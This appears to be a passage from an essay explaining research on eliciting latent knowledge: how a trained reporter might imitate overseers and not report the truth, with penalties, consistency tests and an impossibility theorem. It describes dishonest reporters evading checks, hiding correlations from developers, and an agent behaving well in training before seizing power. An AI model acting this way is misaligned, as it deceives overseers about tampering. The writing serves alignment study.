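A penalty could also count the work the predictor has done by the time the reporter answers. The predictor produces the forecast video last, and the simulator seems to need all of it. Christiano and colleagues imagine a thief who puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond. Long afterwards, the screen rips. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has worked out whether the video will ever reveal the theft.

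Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the predictor needs 10¹³ steps for the whole forecast and infers the theft within the first 3 × 10¹². The translator adds 10¹¹ steps of its own, for a total of 3.1 × 10¹². The simulator requires all 10¹³ of the predictor's steps plus its own inference, so even the simulator that adds only 10⁹ steps uses about three times as much computation as the translator.

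But a reporter doesn't always need the video to predict what people will believe. In the report's counterexample, a robber tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond. The robber is competent enough to leave no clue and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the predictor has inferred the tampering, it can predict that no one watching will think the diamond was stolen, even though it can't yet predict whether the robber will take it.

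A dishonest reporter can exploit this by answering "yes" as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be in the room or the overseer will believe that it is. If the predictor has worked out the tampering after 10¹² steps, this reporter uses about a third as much computation as the translator. Answering this way doesn't cause errors in training, because the label is whatever the overseer believes. With a very large predictor, even a small chance of stopping early can make a long search for such an argument worthwhile.

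Better-informed overseers recognise more kinds of tampering and would not believe the picture in those cases, which reduces the damage. The rule still gives the wrong answer for tampering that Z\* doesn't cover. Training can favour the rule as long as it sometimes saves time on the training videos, for example when the diamond is safe and the predictor works out early that the overseer will think so.

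The Alignment Research Center found the same problem in entries to its prize contest in early 2022. Several entrants proposed a penalty for using too many of the predictor's internal values. But it sometimes takes fewer of these values to determine what a person will believe than to determine what is true.

### Checking answers against each other

Christiano and colleagues are more optimistic about combining such penalties with tests that compare a reporter's answers across many situations. In their example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops them, and the vault succeeds 1% of the time. A pattern of memory access raises the chance of tampering to 49%. People can see the pattern but don't know what it does, so they put the chance of tampering at 1%. The predictor forecasts that the diamond will appear safe in about half the cases with this pattern.

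A simulator of these people assigns equal probability to two explanations for a reassuring picture, so it attributes half of the pictures to tampering and half to a successful defence. Across all cases with the pattern, it reports each explanation 25% of the time but hardly ever reports both. Independent events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%, and the two coincide about as often as they would by chance. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose two explanations coincide much less often than chance would predict.

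If an overseer's Z\* explains the memory pattern, the error and the odd correlation both disappear. The correlation would remain for the motor trick, as long as people noticed that the diamond appears safe unusually often after certain motor movements. The test is therefore a valuable addition to informed labels, because it could reveal a gap in Z\* that no label exposes.

A dishonest reporter might learn to hide the correlation by adjusting its answers. This would require information about which of the overseer's beliefs are wrong and in which direction, and getting it seems to require running the predictor on many other inputs. The report describes a way to do this with less computation. If people's model has N nodes and the predictor has 10¹² × N, a model with 2N nodes might be good enough to find people's mistakes. The reporter could run this model a million times with a tiny fraction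 of the computation needed for one pass over the predictor.

A large Z\* makes this much harder. If the adopted model has 10¹⁰ nodes, the intermediate model has 2 × 10¹⁰, and ten passes over it already take twice as much computation as translation does in the invented example.

Christiano and colleagues compare the hope behind these tests with a result in complexity theory. A weak examiner can verify far more claims by questioning two powerful witnesses who cannot communicate than by questioning one, because the witnesses have great trouble coordinating false stories. A reporter faces a similar difficulty when it can't predict which of its other answers the developers will compare with a given one. But Christiano and colleagues suspect that some strategy for appearing consistent always exists, and in some cases it may take little computation to find.

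Many of the 197 proposals that the Alignment Research Center received in its contest relied on other differences between the two reporters. One proposal rewarded answers that change with the predictor's state, since the simulator gives the same answer whenever the picture is the same. A simulator could get around this by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the explanations an overseer would consider possible. Another proposal penalised a reporter whose internal workings help a second model predict human behaviour, but a scrambled simulator could give the same answers while being useless for anything else.

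Both counterexamples assume that simulation takes so much less computation than translation that the reporter can do the extra work and still use less. In the table's example, a simulator of the overseer with the small model could do 100 times more computation before it lost this advantage, while a simulator of the overseer with the large model has no advantage to lose. Better overseers and additional penalties are therefore more effective together, even if neither is enough alone.

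If Christiano and colleagues had to deploy a powerful AI without a complete solution, they would train many reporters with different penalties and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. They reason that a reporter that does well in training but later fails is probably imitating people, and that such a reporter would give false reassurance more often than a false alarm. This stops being true if training rewards a reporter for raising alarms or merely for disagreeing with the others. The method also needs at least one reporter that detects the tampering. They would include imitative generalization in this collection if they could get it to work.

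### Between a Z\* that knows too little and one that nobody can use

These penalties matter because better labels alone lead to a dilemma. If Z\* leaves out some of what the predictor has learned, the simulator of the informed overseer can match the labels and still miss some tampering. If Z\* includes all of it, Z\* may describe the world in terms people can't connect to diamonds, so they can't use it to write the labels.

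Some middle cases would be good enough. Z\* might lack much of the predictor's knowledge but contain everything that could be used to deceive the vault's owner. The simulator of the informed overseer would then answer correctly about the diamond, and developers wouldn't need a translator. This is plausible for a simple vault with a few well-understood sensors. It becomes less plausible as the AI controls more of the world, because almost any piece of knowledge could contribute to a deception. Overseers would also have no direct way to tell whether Z\* was missing a trick they had never thought of.

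A more promising possibility is that Z\* has gaps but takes enough computation to simulate that training produces the direct translator anyway. The translator could then report the motor trick even though no overseer understood it. This might work because, by the formula above, the adopted model has to exceed a certain size relative to the predictor but can still be smaller than the predictor.

For this to happen, translation must take less computation than simulation on the training questions, and the reporter must learn a general form of translation. It could instead read the predictor's variables for corrupted memory and rely on the video for everything else. That hybrid would correctly answer every question about the memory trick with little computation, but it would miss the motor trick. The Alignment Research Center expected a similar hybrid from a contest proposal that first compresses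 the predictor's state, because the best compression would probably use direct translation in some places and imitate people in others.

Varied training could make the reporter less likely to learn a hybrid. If operators use hundreds of unrelated tricks, learning where the predictor represents the diamond may be easier than learning a separate warning sign for each trick. But developers can include only tricks that people know, and a reporter might find warning signs that are common to all the known tricks but absent from unknown ones.

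Researchers could test this by teaching one group of overseers about a trick, keeping it from another group, and training the reporter only on the second group's labels. If the reporter still detected the trick, it would have learned something beyond what its overseers knew. Christiano and colleagues suggest a similar comparison, with weaker training data and separate, better-informed overseers to evaluate the results. Success would be evidence for the middle case, though the withheld trick would still be one that people can understand.

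*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes another way to go beyond the available overseers. During training, developers tell a language model how reliable its evaluator is, and they vary that reliability. At deployment, they ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would accept. For the vault, they might train on labels from ordinary observers, people who had learned more science, and people with Z\*, hoping that the model would extrapolate to even better evaluators.

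This could work if the model learns that better evaluators come closer to the truth. But it could instead learn that the best evaluator is someone with Z\* who makes no mistakes. Both fit every label in the training data, so training could still produce the simulator of the informed overseer.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved a general version of this problem. They describe the training environment with a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with added nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. In the vault example, Y would be whether the diamond is there, D the reporter's answer, E the evaluator's verdict, and U the reward, which is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. Arrows into D and E show what the reporter and the evaluator can observe.

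The theorem depends on four definitions:

- **Distributional shift:** a change in the rule that governs one or more variables, such as a new way for the camera's picture to depend on the room.
- **Robust capability:** an agent is robustly capable on a set of shifts if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every one of them.
- **Honesty:** an answer is honest if it is the value that the agent's own model makes most probable, given what the agent observes.
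- **Indifference:** a training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either.

This is a fairly weak notion of honesty. A reporter that assigns a 49% probability to tampering counts as honest if it answers "no" when asked about tampering, even though the diamond's owner would very much want to know that probability.

The theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but makes some under another shift. If the training strategy does not distinguish between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator.

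The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same behaviour is best for both goals. An agent that tries to match the evaluator everywhere is therefore robustly capable in training. An indifferent strategy may produce this agent, which gives the wrong answer whenever the evaluator does.

In the companion theorem, about learnable mistakes in training, a mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Unpredictable mistakes are less harmful. If an evaluator misjudges one video in 100 at random, the truth is still the best guess about the verdict, so the agent still does best by being honest. But if Z\* has a gap, an informed overseer makes the same mistake every time, and a reporter can learn to predict it.

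The main theorem covers any kind of evaluator, so it generally applies to informed overseers. Z\* may correct many of an overseer's mistakes, but one remaining mistake outside training is enough for the theorem to apply. The possible shifts include changes to how the evaluator reaches its verdict, so it is hard to imagine a real overseer who would never make a mistake under any of them.

In their formal setup, Friedl and colleagues assume that the evaluator has the correct model of the world, in effect a perfect Z\*, though they acknowledge that this is too optimistic. The evaluator can still be wrong because it may observe less than the agent does. In the vault, this would happen if the predictor received data from a sensor that overseers couldn't see.

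If an overseer with a perfect Z\* also saw everything the predictor saw and drew equally good conclusions, there would be no mistake for the agent to copy, and the theorem wouldn't apply. But that overseer would need a Z\* that matches the predictor, and people may be unable to use such a Z\*. The theorem leaves out this difficulty because it assumes a shared set of variables and assumes that each question clearly refers to one of them.

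The companion theorem also assumes that the agent's answer affects only its reward. This assumption holds for a reporter that answers questions about stored videos, but not for one whose answers determine what the vault does next.

The theorem doesn't cover training with a penalty on computation, because the penalty makes training favor some networks over others. It also doesn't cover feedback based on the network's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work. Their result is therefore a good reason not to rely on better labels alone, but it doesn't settle whether imitative generalization could work when combined with such a penalty or such feedback.

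### Playing the game and removing the tricks

One of the report's repairs is the plan, described earlier, to extract a direct translator from a reporter that also uses tricks to answer faster. The reporter that stops early when a robber controls the camera might translate the predictor's variables in most cases and otherwise use its rule about belief.

If developers knew the tricks in advance, they could deal with them fairly easily. They would hold the tricks fixed and search for the translator that scored best in combination with them. The search would not select a human simulator, because by assumption the best strategy includes translation. The developers would then remove the tricks and use the translator alone.

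Nobody will generally know the tricks, since they depend on the predictor, the overseers and the training data. People with AI assistance therefore play the question-answering game themselves, and the search has to find the tricks along with the translation. Suppose it finds an explanation of how to locate the diamond in the predictor's state and an instruction to answer "yes" at once if a robber has permanent control of the camera. When the developers later ask for true answers, the players keep using the explanation and ignore the instruction.

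The method is appealing because people know why they are using each piece of information. A network trained to get a high score may have no separate part that translates, but a person can understand the difference between winning a game and telling the truth. Christiano and colleagues also think the human prior should help the search find good strategies.

Developers may still be unable to make the penalties strong enough, and the search may still fail to match gradient descent. If gradient descent can find a trick that the search misses, developers who use the search will not learn about it.

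People must also recognise which entries are tricks. The instruction to answer "yes" when a robber controls the camera is obviously one. An entry that supposedly locates the diamond but actually locates a picture of it would be much harder to spot. Penalties would make such an entry less likely if they were larger for it than for the correct entry, but otherwise the overseers must still check what a variable means.

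Removing the tricks also means people must use the translation on questions where the search never tested it. Suppose the rule about cameras answered 200 of 1,000 training questions, and the translation answered the other 800. Without the rule, people would have to use the translation for those 200 as well. They include the cases with a compromised camera, where a correct answer matters most. Developers could switch the rule off for part of the search, but they would then need reliable labels for some of these cases.

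### Learning what an agent knows

Imitative generalization might also let developers avoid training a dangerous agent, as in the cake-making plan. They would search for Cakey's knowledge of baking and the world without its goal of getting top marks.

The report's appendix on learned optimizers makes concrete the hope that such knowledge is smaller than the agent that holds it. A learned optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Suppose a predictor contains a smaller model of the world and uses it to choose the way of reasoning that should give the best forecast. The predictor has to contain both the smaller model and the machinery for using it. If people with AI assistance can use the smaller model just as well, gradient descent would need to learn only that model, and people would supply the aims.

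This assumes that the knowledge is separable from the agent and simpler than it, but some of an agent's knowledge may be habits that work only in pursuit of its goal. It also assumes that people with assistance can use the knowledge as effectively as the agent could. If they can't, someone will have a reason to train the agent anyway.

The plan still needs an honest reporter to interpret any opaque simulation the search finds, and Christiano and colleagues think much of the plan's difficulty comes from this step. If training produced a simulator of the informed overseer instead, people would get reassuring answers about the futures they most needed to reject.

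An agent can also create new knowledge while it works. The report describes a predictor that uses an inner model to choose which calculations to run on a kind of scratchpad. One of those calculations might train another model, which could learn things that the inner model doesn't know. Developers would then need honest answers from both models. For a predictor that trains a new model for each problem, Christiano and colleagues suggest using imitative generalization to show people where that training happens, so that people can use their method on each new model to get honest answers from it. Otherwise the outer reporter may train an inner reporter to say what people would say. The researchers have only preliminary ideas about how to do this and cannot tell how hard it will be until they have solved the simpler case.

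Even with honest answers, people would have to judge the predicted futures. Christiano and colleagues propose that these people ask only simple questions. Someone could compare possible versions of themselves a day later, find out which had eaten and stayed safe, and choose the one whose judgment they would most trust. That version would choose a successor in the same way, until a version far enough in the future could evaluate the long-term results. The people at each step wouldn't need to understand the distant future, but they would need to avoid small errors that accumulate.

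These simple questions can miss subtle manipulation. Christiano and colleagues imagine an advertisement, chosen with superhuman skill, that makes someone devote their life to paperclips five years later. Nothing would look wrong the next day. They hope to detect such cases by comparing many futures that seem equally good in advance. If the person values paperclips only in the future with that advertisement, the result is suspect. They regard this as their best guess and expect many complications.

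Even if people's scores were excellent, the replacement for Cakey would still be a trained agent, so it could behave well during training to serve some other aim and then seize power once it was in use. Christiano and colleagues think that learning what an agent knows might help with this too, but developers would have to apply it to the replacement as well as to the original.
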